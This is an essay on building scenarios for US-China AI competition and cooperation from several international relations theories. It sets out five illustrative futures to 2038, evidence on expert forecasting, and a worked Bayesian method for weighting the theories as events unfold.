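Some Chinese companies openly want more than adoption. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that his goal is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, spoke in 2025 of building superintelligence. In its 2017 national AI plan, the government aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Mint, drawing on Bloomberg, reports that senior people in Chinese AI, unlike some of their American counterparts, have generally not called for a slowdown on safety grounds.

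Chip controls make this harder to interpret. A government that wanted to race but could not get enough chips would also talk about adoption and cheap models. China's choices if the shortage eased would be more informative. If Beijing directed most of the extra chips to one or two laboratories for enormous training runs, that would be good evidence of a race. If cloud companies spread them among factories, hospitals and shops, adoption would look like the real priority.

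For now, the evidence fits a Chinese government that puts AI adoption first and lets its laboratories pursue frontier models with the chips they can get. If that is right, Beijing would give up less by accepting a cap on training runs than most race scenarios assume. Inspections and any lead the United States kept would be harder to negotiate.

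## Building a scenario set from several theories

Whether Beijing accepts a cap on training runs in a scenario depends on the theory the author applies to China. The same is true of most other events, so an author who uses only one theory will write a set of scenarios that all follow from it. An author can instead base different scenarios in the set on different theories. Political scientists have developed several methods that help with this, though they designed them for other subjects.

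### Four existing methods

Steven Bernstein, Richard Ned Lebow, Janice Gross Stein and Steven Weber proposed forward reasoning in "God Gave Physics the Easy Problems" (2000). They thought international politics resembles evolutionary biology, which can explain how a species arose but could not have predicted it. They therefore gave up on single forecasts and traced several paths forward from the present. An analyst lists the forces that drive events, separates what is already settled from what is uncertain, and writes a plot for each way the main uncertainties could turn out. For example, China's shortage of advanced chips in early 2027 is more or less settled, but whether Washington will sell it more chips in 2028 is not. The analyst then names early signs that would show which plot is unfolding, and revises the plots as those signs appear or fail to appear.

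Iver Neumann and Erik Øverland's "International Relations and Policy Planning" (2004) focuses more on the people doing the planning. Their method, perspectivist scenario building, assumes that the futures people can see depend on their position. A planner using it for AI might ask an export-control official, a chip engineer and a diplomat from a small country what each takes for granted, then write a future from each standpoint instead of averaging them. *NORWAY2030* (Øverland, Neumann and colleagues, 2020) presents five scenarios for the Norwegian public sector, and its first chapter describes perspectivist scenario building as a move away from socioeconomic planning.

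Daniel and Ditrych (2024), in *Foresight in a state of war and geopolitical tensions*, credit both methods with directing attention to a causal process, a chain of linked events with turning points where the outcome could have been different. They designed their own method for an EU-funded study of how Russia, China, Türkiye and the United States might behave in Eastern Europe and the Western Balkans. The researchers scan for early signals, write the narratives, and then test how the EU could respond. Partners from both regions take part so that the scenarios include expectations from the regions as well as from Brussels.

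In *The Future of U.S.-China Relations* (2005), the Princeton political scientist Aaron Friedberg asked whether the United States and China were bound to come into conflict. He was classifying a debate rather than writing scenarios, and he found optimists and pessimists within each of the three main theories. The table summarizes the six positions.

| | Optimists expect | Pessimists expect |
|---|---|---|
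| Realists | China's power and aims to stay limited, and a mild security dilemma | China's power and aims to grow, and a severe security dilemma |
| Liberals | Trade, institutions and a more democratic China to keep the peace | An insecure authoritarian government and a crusading democracy to provoke each other |
| Constructivists | Regular contact to soften each side's view of the other | Crises to harden those views |

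To turn this grid into scenarios, an author can pick a cell, write the future in which its causes dominate, and then ask how the causes in the other cells would affect it. Friedberg allows that one set of forces may overwhelm the rest, or that several may reinforce or oppose one another. Choosing either the optimistic or the pessimistic version of each of the three theories gives eight mixtures. In one of them, China's power grows as the realist pessimists expect, but trade gives both governments a reason to keep the rivalry within limits. Friedberg himself later settled on a mixture of realist and liberal pessimism. In *Aaron Friedberg's Position*, he traces the rivalry both to the shifting balance of power and to the two countries' very different political regimes.

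The fourth method, Multiple Scenario Generation, comes from intelligence analysis. In *Theory-infused and policy-relevant*, Sus and Hadeed (2020) recommend it to international relations scholars, whom they find hesitant to use scenarios at all. A group first lists the drivers that could change the outcome and defines two extremes for each. It then draws a two-by-two matrix for every pair of drivers and sketches a story for each cell. Five drivers form ten pairs and therefore 40 stories, from which the group picks a handful to develop. Sus and Hadeed used the method in the Dahrendorf Foresight Project, at a two-day workshop in Berlin in October 2018 with 21 scholars and practitioners from 12 countries.

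The group in Berlin sorted its drivers with a checklist called STEMPLE+, whose letters stand for subjects such as society, technology, economics and the military. A checklist like this keeps people from forgetting a subject, but they can still overlook a theory. For example, someone could enter "trade" under economics, "alliances" under politics and "arms spending" under the military, and assume in all three cases that states care only about relative gains.

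### From 24 combinations to 18

A more direct procedure is to vary the theoretical assumptions themselves. There are four to choose:

- Cooperation lasts because of the balance of power (realism), inspections and repeated dealings (liberal institutionalism), or shared ideas (constructivism).
- Each state acts as a whole, or as a collection of agencies, legislatures and firms.
- Two powers matter, or more than two.
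- An American lead in AI calms other states, or provokes them.

This gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations, some of which make no sense. Johansen (2017), in *Scenario modelling with morphological analysis*, describes how to remove such combinations, with an example from Norwegian defence planning. He defines every possible threat to Norway by its actor, goal, method and means, then excludes combinations that are logically contradictory or impossible in the real world. The rest fall into six classes, from strategic attack to criminality.

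Another reason to exclude a combination is that it contradicts the theory it is meant to express. Balance-of-power realism explains outcomes by the distribution of power among states, each treated as a single actor, so it cannot produce a future that depends on a Senate vote. That removes the four realist combinations with divided states. The theory also predicts that other states will arm or combine against a leader, which removes two more combinations, in which a lead calms them. Eighteen combinations remain: two realist, eight institutionalist and eight constructivist.

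These exclusions depend on a narrow definition of realism. Waltz never denied that domestic politics affects foreign policy, but he left it out of his theory, and later "neoclassical" realists put it back in. Hegemonic stability theory, which many scholars class as realist, predicts that a lead will be stabilizing. An author who wants to include these versions of realism should keep the combinations they allow. In either case, it helps to state the theory behind each exclusion so that readers can question it.

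Theory can easily enter a scenario set without anyone naming it. Grand-Clément's *International Security in 2045* describes a United Nations project in which a group of experts built five scenarios for the UN's hundredth anniversary. They started from 73 neutrally worded factors, including the number of great powers and governments' attitudes to multilateralism. They shortlisted some of these factors, wrote several projections for each, and judged which projections were consistent with each other. An expert who judges that strong support for multilateralism is inconsistent with rivalry among several great powers is applying a theory, even if the factors are worded neutrally. Grand-Clément published the material so that others could reuse it, and expects that different experts would have arrived at different scenarios.

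### Choosing five that differ

Eighteen futures are too many to write. To choose five, an author can count how many of the four assumptions differ between each pair of futures. At best, every pair differs on at least two. Five futures cannot all differ from one another on three or more, because every pair would then have to differ on at least two of the last three assumptions, and at most four combinations of those can do that. The following five achieve the best result, as do several other groups.

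| Future | What makes cooperation last | States | Powers | A US lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing Window | Balance of power | Whole | Two | Provokes |
| Open Account | Inspections and repeated dealings | Whole | More than two | Calms |
| Unratified Cap | Inspections and repeated dealings | Divided | Two | Provokes |
| Quiet Rule | Shared ideas | Whole | Two | Calms |
| Foreign Machines | Shared ideas | Divided | More than two | Provokes |

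All five scenarios start from the situation in December 2026: an American lead of disputed size, the chip controls that Washington tightened in November, the new dialogue on AI with Beijing, the Shenzhen understanding on human involvement in military operations, and allies who remember losing Fable 5 in June. If they started from different facts, nobody could tell whether the theories or the facts made the endings differ.

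The scenarios run to 2038, which leaves twelve years for states' aims to change. *Comparing Political Futures*, a critical review of scenarios in the study of particular countries and regions, reports that policymakers usually commission forecasts for 10 to 20 years ahead because these are close enough to guide policy.

### The five futures

In Closing Window, Washington tightens chip controls again in 2027 and 2028, and its lead grows. China has no ally strong enough to restore the balance, and its leaders conclude that their position will only get worse. In 2029, American systems start finding flaws in Chinese military networks faster than Chinese engineers can repair them. Beijing responds by stopping ships carrying chips from leaving Taiwan and demanding an end to the controls. Neither side will risk a nuclear war, so they settle into a truce in which each could wreck the other's data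 centres. An early sign would be China paying a lot extra to spread out its data centres or put them underground.

Open Account begins with a second sudden cut-off in 2027, which drives many foreign customers away from American companies. Washington then promises its partners 90 days' notice before it withdraws any model, and the partners let American inspectors check how they use the models. Europe, Japan and India sign, and set up shared testing centres with the United States. In 2030 criminals misuse an American model in a serious attack, and Washington keeps to the notice period anyway. This is the turning point, because it gives the partners evidence that Washington will keep its promise. In 2033, once inspectors can visit both China and the United States, China joins the testing arrangement so that its companies can sell to the members. An early sign of this scenario would be any agreement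 in which Washington limits its freedom to cut off an ally.

In Unratified Cap, the American and Chinese presidents agree in 2029 to limit training runs, with joint inspections that both technical teams think would work. As the American lead grows, the companies that hold it lobby senators against the limit, and Chinese agencies refuse to open their sites until the Senate has voted. In 2030 the treaty gets 63 of the 67 Senate votes it needs. The Chinese government suspects that the White House never meant to ratify it, and both countries go back to large training runs. Readers could watch for negotiators who bring home a text that no senator and no Chinese planning official has seen.

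In Quiet Rule, the understanding on human involvement gradually becomes a taboo. Both presidents repeat it at every summit, and by 2029 it is in both armed forces' standing orders. In 2031 an American government that feels secure in its lead closes a programme for autonomous strikes and shows Chinese officers that it has done so. Beijing closes one of its own. The turning point is a naval crisis in 2034, when a commander could win an engagement by handing it to an AI system and the president forbids it, citing the rule. After that, officers in both countries plan as if the option did not exist, and by 2038 neither government has asked for inspections. An early sign of this scenario would be both governments publicly describing the understanding as a limit on their own forces.

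Foreign Machines describes the future that Friedberg's constructivist pessimists would expect. From 2027, political parties and domestic AI companies in Europe, India and the Gulf campaign against foreign models, and the growing American lead makes their warnings easy to believe. In 2031, a software fault disables a payment system for four days. Engineers soon find an ordinary cause, but most voters blame a foreign government. Legislatures in several countries expel foreign testing teams, and an agreement to share incident reports collapses even though every member was complying with it. By 2038, there are five blocs with separate AI systems and hardly any contact between their engineers. An early sign of this future would be politicians opposing an ally's models because of where they come from, regardless of test results.

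### What the set shows that a race-or-cooperate grid does not

An ordinary grid might cross "race or cooperate" with "slow or fast AI progress". Its racing scenarios would include something like Closing Window, and its cooperative ones part of Open Account, though probably without the Europeans, Japanese and Indians. The other three scenarios are new. In Unratified Cap, both leaders want to cooperate and still fail, which would count as a race on the grid. Quiet Rule has restraint without a treaty. In Foreign Machines, cooperation breaks down although nobody has cheated.

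A planner can then compare how policies do in each set. The ratings below are judgments from an American planner's point of view, and another planner might change several of them.

| Future | Tighter chip controls on China | Promised notice before cutting off partners | Early talks with legislators and agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race (slow or fast) | Good | Not shown | Not shown |
| Cooperation (slow or fast) | Little effect | Not shown | Not shown |
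| Closing Window | Poor | Little effect | Little effect |
| Open Account | Mixed | Good | Some help |
| Unratified Cap | Poor | Little effect | Good |
| Quiet Rule | Mixed | Little effect | Little effect |
| Foreign Machines | Poor | Good | Some help |

Tighter chip controls look like a safe choice in the ordinary grid, where they slow the rival in a race and do little harm otherwise, but they look much worse in the five futures. In Closing Window, they widen the American lead while China can still respond. In Unratified Cap, they give Chinese agencies a reason to keep their sites closed, and in Foreign Machines they support the claim that foreign governments use technology as a weapon. The results are mixed in Open Account and Quiet Rule, where the controls help preserve a lead that has a calming effect but make it harder for China to join the testing arrangement or to believe in American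 restraint.

The comparison shows that the case for chip controls depends heavily on how other countries react while the lead is growing. A planner who used only the ordinary grid could have recommended the controls without considering those reactions. The comparison does not prove that controls are a bad policy, because they rate as poor in exactly the three futures where a lead provokes other countries, and an author who thinks that a lead calms them would reject that assumption in all three.

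The other two policies are "not shown" in the ordinary grid because it contains no partners or ratifiers. Promised notice requires giving up fairly little and does well in two futures, so it may deserve more attention than it would get in a two-power set.

The ordinary grid's one clear advantage is that it varies the speed of AI progress. Closing Window depends on fast progress, since American systems have to become dangerous to Chinese networks within about three years. Writing a slow and a fast version of each future would double the set to ten. Marking the links in each chain that would no longer hold if progress were slower or faster takes less work.

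### Generating futures by computer

A group working by hand will miss some futures. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) describes a program that automates part of the work. An analyst tells the program who the actors are, what each wants, which events can happen and what each event requires. The program starts from a given situation, finds the different outcomes that a fixed number of events could lead to, and returns a story for each. It doesn't rank the stories by likelihood, so it gives familiar futures no preference over strange ones.

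In one test, the program started from the relationships among six countries on 1 January 2021, taken from a database of news events. Six countries form 15 pairs, and each pair could be at war or at peace, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible combinations. With at most five events, the program reached eight outcomes. Five of the pairs were at war in at least one of these outcomes. Three wars broke out among the six countries in the next five years, all between pairs among those five. Picking five of the 15 pairs at random would include all three only about 2 per cent of the time.

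Random picking is a low standard, though, because anyone who followed the news in 2021 could have named some of the hostile pairs. The researchers also wrote their model after the wars had started, so hindsight may have helped them. In a second test, on shipping routes, the program found the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal and the 2023 diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but missed the factory stoppages of January 2024.

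The program's most useful feature for an author with several theories is that it accepts rules about a whole story, such as that an oil embargo can last only while the cartel behind it stays united. A theory of international politics could be written as a rule of this kind. A realist rule might be that an agreement ends once a member can break it and would come out ahead of its rivals by doing so. An institutionalist rule might be that an agreement lasts as long as inspectors catch most violations. An author could run the same starting situation under each rule and see which futures appear under only one of them. The program would still find only futures made of events that somebody had thought to include.

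### How a set from several theories goes wrong

Writing one scenario for each of three theories is the simplest approach, but it usually produces caricatures. The realist scenario ends in war, the institutionalist one in a treaty, and the constructivist one in a change of heart. Readers then choose the theory they already believed and ignore the other two scenarios. Friedberg's grid guards against this well because it requires both a hopeful and a gloomy version of each theory. The five futures above include both versions for institutionalism and constructivism, but only Closing Window for realism. A sixth could use Glaser's defensive realism to describe two suspicious governments that keep a narrow limit on AI in nuclear command because each is safer with it.

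Readers also take equal space for equal likelihood. Abdelwahed and colleagues follow the usual convention that a scenario only has to be possible, so all the scenarios in a set count as equally plausible. A minister who reads five chapters of the same length may still conclude that each scenario has a 20 per cent chance. Counting each theory's combinations is just as misleading a guide to likelihood. Of the 18 surviving combinations, two (11 per cent) are realist and eight (44 per cent) are institutionalist. There are fewer realist ones because balance-of-power realism excludes more combinations, which doesn't make it less likely to be true. If an author gave each theory a one-third chance and divided it equally among that theory's combinations, each realist combination would get 1/6 and each institutionalist combination 1/24. The author has to judge the likelihood of each theory separately,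 on evidence.

An author can also choose theories to fit a conclusion. Someone who opposes chip controls could fill a set with scenarios in which a technological lead provokes rivals, and someone who favours them could do the reverse. Both sets would look rigorous. It helps to fix the assumptions and exclusions before rating any policy, and to publish both. A stricter check is to ask a colleague who disagrees about the policy to choose the five futures from the same 18. If the policy's rating reverses, the planner should report that the rating depends on the choice of theory.

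Finally, there may be too many futures to use. Multiple Scenario Generation can easily produce 40 stories, and a minister will probably remember four or five. The best way to reduce the number is to merge futures that call for the same decisions. A Dutch ministry might merge Closing Window with Unratified Cap if it would prepare for both by protecting its chip-equipment exports. The American negotiators of a training limit could not merge them, because early talks with senators matter in only one. Merging should come after the stories are written, since it's hard to tell from a row in a table what a future would require. *Comparing Political Futures* criticises many published scenarios for being formulaic and offering a standardised range of options, which is likely to happen when writers choose the number and type of scenarios first.

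### The objection that practitioners do not need theory

An official who has negotiated with Beijing for twenty years may see no need to build scenarios from several theories. She knows which ministries matter, how long approvals take and what her counterparts said last time. She might add that academic theories have a poor record, since most scholars of international relations did not foresee the end of the Cold War.

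Officials may rely on a theory without stating it. At a workshop in Geneva in 2006, a political scientists' project called Bridging the Gap presented a scenario in which a financial crisis began in the United States and caused a global recession. According to *Scenario analysis and political science*, published by Oxford University Press, many participants called the scenario impossible or a waste of time. The organisers had combined several visible trends, including an American housing bubble, and asked what might follow. They had not predicted the crisis that began a year later. Participants who called the scenario impossible were relying on a theory of how the financial system worked, but nobody could examine that theory because they did not state it.

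The sceptics in Geneva included scholars as well as policymakers, so knowing a lot of theory is not enough by itself. *Comparing Political Futures* cites Ofira Seliktar's explanation that so few people predicted the Soviet collapse because forecasters failed to recognise or question the paradigms they worked within. Many of these forecasters were academics who knew plenty of theory, but they lacked a second theory under which a collapse was possible.

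The official is right that a good scenario needs her knowledge. No theory could identify which senators in Unratified Cap would listen to the companies, or which Chinese agency controls access to a data centre. She also doesn't need words like "constructivism". An author can ask her to complete the sentence "this agreement would last as long as...", then ask a colleague who disagrees with her to do the same. Each answer can be the starting point for a different scenario.

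## Putting probabilities on the theories and checking them against events

Each way of completing that sentence implies a forecast. An agreement should survive a shift in the balance of power if it depends only on inspectors being able to detect cheating, but not if it depends on neither side getting far ahead. An author can therefore give each theory a weight, meaning the probability that its forecasts are the ones to trust, and revise the weights as events unfold. The value of doing this depends partly on whether holding a theory helps people forecast.

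### Does holding a theory improve forecasts?

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected political experts' forecasts for about twenty years and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Tetlock (2007) put the total at 28,000 forecasts by 284 experts in a talk, *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*. A typical question had three possible outcomes, such as a country's defence spending rising, falling or staying about the same, and the experts divided 100 per cent among them. Somebody who knew nothing could put a third on each. The experts typically had a doctorate and twelve years' experience, but they barely beat this kind of guessing, according to Collins and LeCompte in reviews that share the book's title.

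Tetlock also placed the experts on several scales based on their answers to questions about their views. One scale ran from realist to institutionalist. Which side they were on made hardly any difference to their accuracy, though LeCompte notes that moderates did better than people near either end. Their style of reasoning mattered more. Borrowing names from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Tetlock called experts who explain most things with one big idea hedgehogs, and those who draw on many ideas and are sceptical of all of them foxes. Hedgehogs did especially badly when they forecast far ahead in their own field. Foxes were more accurate than hedgehogs, but much less accurate than good statistical models.

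A committed realist and a committed institutionalist can both be hedgehogs, so these results favour an author who considers several theories. They don't show that writing the theories down would make anyone more accurate. The nearest experimental evidence comes from later forecasting tournaments. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) describes one that produced more than 150,000 forecasts from 743 people on 199 events. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that less than an hour of training improved accuracy by 6 to 11 per cent. The training was meant to reduce common errors of judgement, so this result supports teaching officials to handle probabilities more than it supports teaching them realism.

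### Do the schools forecast differently?

Between 24 and 27 February 2014, the Teaching, Research, and International Policy (TRIP) Project at the College of William & Mary asked 905 scholars of international relations whether Russian forces would intervene in Ukraine's political crisis. Only 14 per cent said yes, according to Good Authority's *Who predicted Russia's military intervention*. On 28 February, Russian forces controlled Sevastopol airport.

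Scholars who identified with no school did best, closely followed by realists. Liberals did poorly and often gave a firm "no", while many constructivists answered "don't know". The analysis found the same result for liberals after controlling for other characteristics. But 15 per cent of the liberals and constructivists who study international law and organisations got it right, against 7 per cent of the rest. Those percentages represent only about 13 and 10 people. This was also only one event, and according to the analysis, conspiracy theorists who predicted an invasion in every crisis would have got it right too.

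Donovan (2019), in *Scholarly (Over)confidence and Global Predictions*, defends scholars as forecasters. In 2015, 72 per cent of them thought a violent confrontation in the South China Sea before 2020 was unlikely, and 76 per cent expected Greece to keep the euro. Donovan counts both forecasts as successes, but someone who always predicted no change would also have got them right. Donovan also found that the scholars with the most extreme views were the most confident. Asked about war between the United States and its main adversaries within ten years, 11 scholars saw no chance of it and 10 put the average chance above eight out of ten. All but one person in each group were more confident than not, so whether or not war occurs, most of one group will have been confident and wrong.

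The schools' policy preferences are also hard to guess from their theories. In TRIP data discussed on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, realists were more willing than liberals or constructivists to use force against Iran if it was certain that Iran had built a nuclear weapon, but less willing in all the other cases. An author therefore shouldn't infer a school's forecasts from the policies its members support.

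In autumn 2014, the TRIP Project's *TRIP Snap Poll III* asked scholars to rate the likelihood of war between the United States and China over the next decade on a scale from 0 to 10. Carnegie Corporation's *Our Survey Says…* (2015) reports that the scholars thought war with Russia more likely than war with China, and neither very likely. The decade passed without either war. Scholars of every school could have expected that, so the outcome is little help in choosing between the schools.

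### One update, step by step

The absence of an AI treaty raises the same problem. Suppose an author gives realism a weight of 0.5, liberal institutionalism 0.3 and constructivism 0.2. The event to be forecast is that the United States and China sign an agreement by the end of 2028 to limit AI training, with inspections. The figures here are invented to illustrate the method.

| Theory | Weight now | Chance of a limit under the theory | Weight × chance | Weight if they sign | Weight if they don't |
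|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.010 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| Liberal institutionalism | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.045 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Constructivism | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.020 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.075 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The fourth column adds up to 0.075, so the author's overall forecast is a 7.5 per cent chance of a limit. If the two countries sign, the author updates the weights using Bayes' rule, and each theory's new weight is its share of that total. For institutionalism this is 0.045/0.075 = 0.60. If they don't sign, the author multiplies the original weights by the chances of no limit, which are 0.98, 0.85 and 0.90. The products are 0.49, 0.255 and 0.18, which add up to 0.925, so realism's new weight is 0.49/0.925 = 0.53.

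A signed limit would reduce realism's weight by almost three-quarters, but its absence barely changes the weights, because a limit was unlikely under all three theories. Signing was 7.5 times as likely under institutionalism as under realism (0.15/0.02), whereas not signing was only 1.15 times as likely under realism as under institutionalism (0.98/0.85). Even if five two-year periods in a row passed without a limit, and the author treated each as a separate test with the same chances, realism's weight would rise only from 0.50 to 0.64. The lack of a treaty by 2036 would therefore not prove the realists right.

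The result also depends on small probabilities that nobody can estimate well. If the chance of a limit under realism were set at 0.05 instead of 0.02, realism would have a weight of 0.28 after a limit was signed, about twice its weight with the 0.02 estimate.

People also tend to update too little when they are wrong. LeCompte reports that when their forecasts failed, hedgehogs made 19 per cent of the change in their views that Bayes' rule required, and foxes made 59 per cent. After a signed limit, a hedgehog who started with a weight of 0.50 on realism would still have 0.43, and a fox would have 0.28, when both should have 0.13. When their forecasts succeeded, hedgehogs made 80 per cent of the required change. Evenly mixed evidence can therefore make a hedgehog more confident. If one event should raise a theory's weight by 0.10 and another should lower it by 0.10, the hedgehog raises it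 by 0.08, lowers it by about 0.02 and ends up about 0.06 higher.

Weights that add up to 1 imply that exactly one of the theories is right, which few scholars now believe. It makes more sense to treat each weight as the chance that a theory gives the best forecast for this question, and to use different weights for other questions, such as one about a nuclear hotline. An author can also add a row for "none of these" or for a simple base rate, such as how often rival powers have agreed to inspected limits on arms, because simple forecasts can be hard to beat. Bressan, Nygård and Seefeldt (2019), in *Forecasting and Foresight*, report that in an American government project on political instability, models with a few powerful variables did as well as complex ones.

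### Choosing events that separate the theories

A good test is an event that is hard to predict and to which the theories assign very different probabilities. The events in this table come closer to that than a treaty does.

| Event | Realism expects | Liberal institutionalism expects | Constructivism expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| The incident channel between Washington and Beijing opens | Few warnings, because they reveal weaknesses | Regular warnings, because both sides gain from avoiding a misunderstanding | More warnings as officials come to trust each other |
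| One country pulls well ahead while both are keeping an agreement | One of them leaves | The agreement lasts | The agreement lasts if they no longer see each other as enemies |
| Equipment that can reliably monitor AI chips becomes available | No new interest in a limit | Serious talks about a limit | No new interest without better relations |
| Indonesia makes a proposal that Beijing has refused from Washington, on identical terms | Beijing refuses again | Beijing refuses again | Beijing may accept |

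Each of the last three rows distinguishes one theory from the other two, so an author could use them together. They need conditions that don't exist yet, such as an agreement to comply with or working equipment, whereas the incident channel could provide evidence fairly soon.

Suppose the event is that both governments publicly confirm, by the end of 2028, that the channel has carried a warning about a serious AI accident. Suppose also that its probability is 0.2 under realism, 0.6 under institutionalism and 0.4 under constructivism, which gives 0.36 overall. If it happens, realism's weight falls from 0.50 to 0.28. If it doesn't, realism's weight rises to about 0.63, nearly as much as it would after ten years without a treaty. But governments might use the channel without saying so. The author should therefore lower all three probabilities, which would make the absence of a confirmation less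 informative.

The author also has to word the event so that people can later agree on whether it happened. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, found that vague wording was one of the obstacles to checking the accuracy of old long-range forecasts. For example, nobody could score Kyle Chan's remark that an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely "for the foreseeable future", because it has no numerical probability and no date. "A signed, inspected limit" is also too vague, because it leaves open whether a treaty counts if the Senate rejects it, or if inspectors can visit only sites that the host government chooses.

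It may matter who estimates the probabilities. Tetlock and Karvetski (2024) examined forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. In *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, Poast suggests that this is because proliferation is a technical subject and outsiders underestimate how hard it is to build a bomb. If that is right, specialists in verification should be better at judging when chip monitoring will work, but perhaps not at judging whether two presidents will sign an agreement.

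Tetlock and Karvetski also propose that rival schools negotiate bets in advance on questions they disagree on, and keep scorecards that reward people for honouring the bets. In a scenario workshop, a realist and an institutionalist could each write down a probability for every event in the table before the group starts writing the stories.

### Should scenarios have probabilities at all?

Many scenario planners would refuse to assign these probabilities. The best-known dispute over this is about climate change. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published 40 emissions scenarios without saying how likely each was, and Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues describe the debate that followed over how experts should present such uncertainty. One objection to probabilities is that nobody has enough information to estimate them, so the numbers would look more scientific than they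 are. Another is that scenarios are detailed stories, and each added detail makes a story less likely. If Closing Window depends on five events in a row, each with a 70 per cent chance given the ones before, the probability of the whole story is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent.

Vivid details can still make a story seem more likely, as Tetlock found when he had experts work through scenarios about the Japanese economy and the break-up of Canada. Before the exercise, their probabilities added up to about 100 per cent. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158 per cent, according to a summary by the economics website Econlib (2006). The experts also raised their probabilities for things that did not happen. Foxes who specialised in the subject were affected most, because they took every story seriously, while hedgehogs dismissed the ones that didn't fit their theory.

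This result is awkward for anyone who builds scenarios from several theories, since the method encourages people to think like foxes. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 100 per cent only partly corrects the problem because, as LeCompte notes, scenarios inflate the probability of change more than that of the status quo. For example, an expert might start with 60 per cent on Canada staying together and 40 per cent on its breaking up, and end with 66 and 92 after reading the scenarios. Dividing both by their total of 158 per cent gives 42 and 58 per cent, so the expert now thinks a break-up more likely than not without having learned anything about Canada. A better precaution is to write down the probabilities before reading the scenarios, and afterwards change them only for a reason one can state.

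There is also little evidence that scenarios improve decisions in other ways. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009) reviewed 52 studies and found "little compelling evidence" for the large benefits that people often claim. Only one of the studies measured the effect on organisations' performance. It found that companies that used scenarios had higher profits in two British industries, but more profitable companies may have had more money to spend on planning.

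The main argument for probabilities is that people who choose between policies need some idea of which futures matter most. *Climate scenarios with probabilities via maximum entropy and indirect elicitation* (Rebonato, Melin and Zhang, 2026) presents two ways of assigning them for climate change. One spreads probability as evenly as the known facts allow, and the other infers the likelihood of future policies from economists' estimates of the damage that carbon emissions do. An earlier version, described by the EDHEC Climate Institute, used 5,905 such estimates from 207 studies. Nothing similar exists for AI treaties, so the probabilities in scenarios about them will be personal judgements for some time.

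Planners can often manage with much less than a full set of probabilities. Bressan and colleagues recommend considering robust decision making, a method that tests a proposed policy under many sets of assumptions to find which futures make it succeed or fail. For example, in the previous section's five futures, tighter chip controls seemed to do badly when an American lead provokes other countries. Suppose the controls bring a benefit of 2 units if a lead calms other countries and a harm of 3 if it provokes them. The expected benefit equals the expected harm when 2(1 − p) = 3p, where p is the chance that a lead provokes, so p = 0.4. The planner only needs to know whether p is above or below 40 per cent, and people with different theories may be able to agree on that.

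### Theories that can explain anything

This approach fails if a theory's supporters can reinterpret it to fit whatever happens. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a column in The Japan Times (2022) called it curious that commentators treated realism as discredited by a war that realists had more or less predicted. *Realism after Ukraine* (2022) argues that realism has explained international politics poorly, whatever credit Mearsheimer gets for his warnings about NATO expansion. Both could cite the same war as evidence, partly because no one had agreed beforehand what would count as a success for realism.

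Some forecasts that look like failures were conditional. In 1990 Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to the instability of its past, but he stated in a footnote that he was assuming NATO would dissolve. NATO expanded instead. Poast concludes that the forecast was quite accurate. That seems too generous, because the forecast was never tested. But Poast is right that good theories make conditional forecasts, and an author should record the conditions along with the probabilities.

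LeCompte lists seven defences that experts use when their forecasts fail, including that the timing was off, that it was a close call and that an outside shock intervened. Any of these can be true, but they become a problem when people use them to change the original probability. Suppose Washington and Beijing sign an inspected limit in 2028, and a realist says that great powers naturally sign agreements that suit them, so the probability under realism was 0.15 all along. Using 0.15 in the earlier calculation would raise realism's weight from 0.50 to 0.54, even though this was the outcome originally given the lowest probability under realism. Using the number written down beforehand would reduce the weight to 0.13.

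Bayes' rule penalises vagueness if people commit to probabilities in advance. The probabilities that an event will and won't happen must add up to 1, so a theory can't get full credit for both. A realist can put 0.5 on each to be safe, but realism will then become less probable relative to any theory that put more than 0.5 on what happened.

Judging a whole theory this way might be unfair. *Tracking Forecasting Accuracy of Geopolitical Schools of Thought* (2024) points out that theories hold "other things being equal", which they almost never are in world politics. It argues that a theorist's forecasting record reveals little about whether the theory is true, but quite a lot about how far to trust that theorist's claims about policy. The weights in a scenario set are therefore best read as applying to particular versions of the theories, with the chances their supporters accepted. The narrow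 balance-of-power realism behind Closing Window might give an inspected limit a chance of 0.02, while Glaser's defensive realism might give it 0.10. Using 0.10, a signed limit would reduce realism's weight only from 0.50 to 0.43. An author who takes both versions seriously should give them separate rows in the table before the event, so that nobody can switch between them afterwards.
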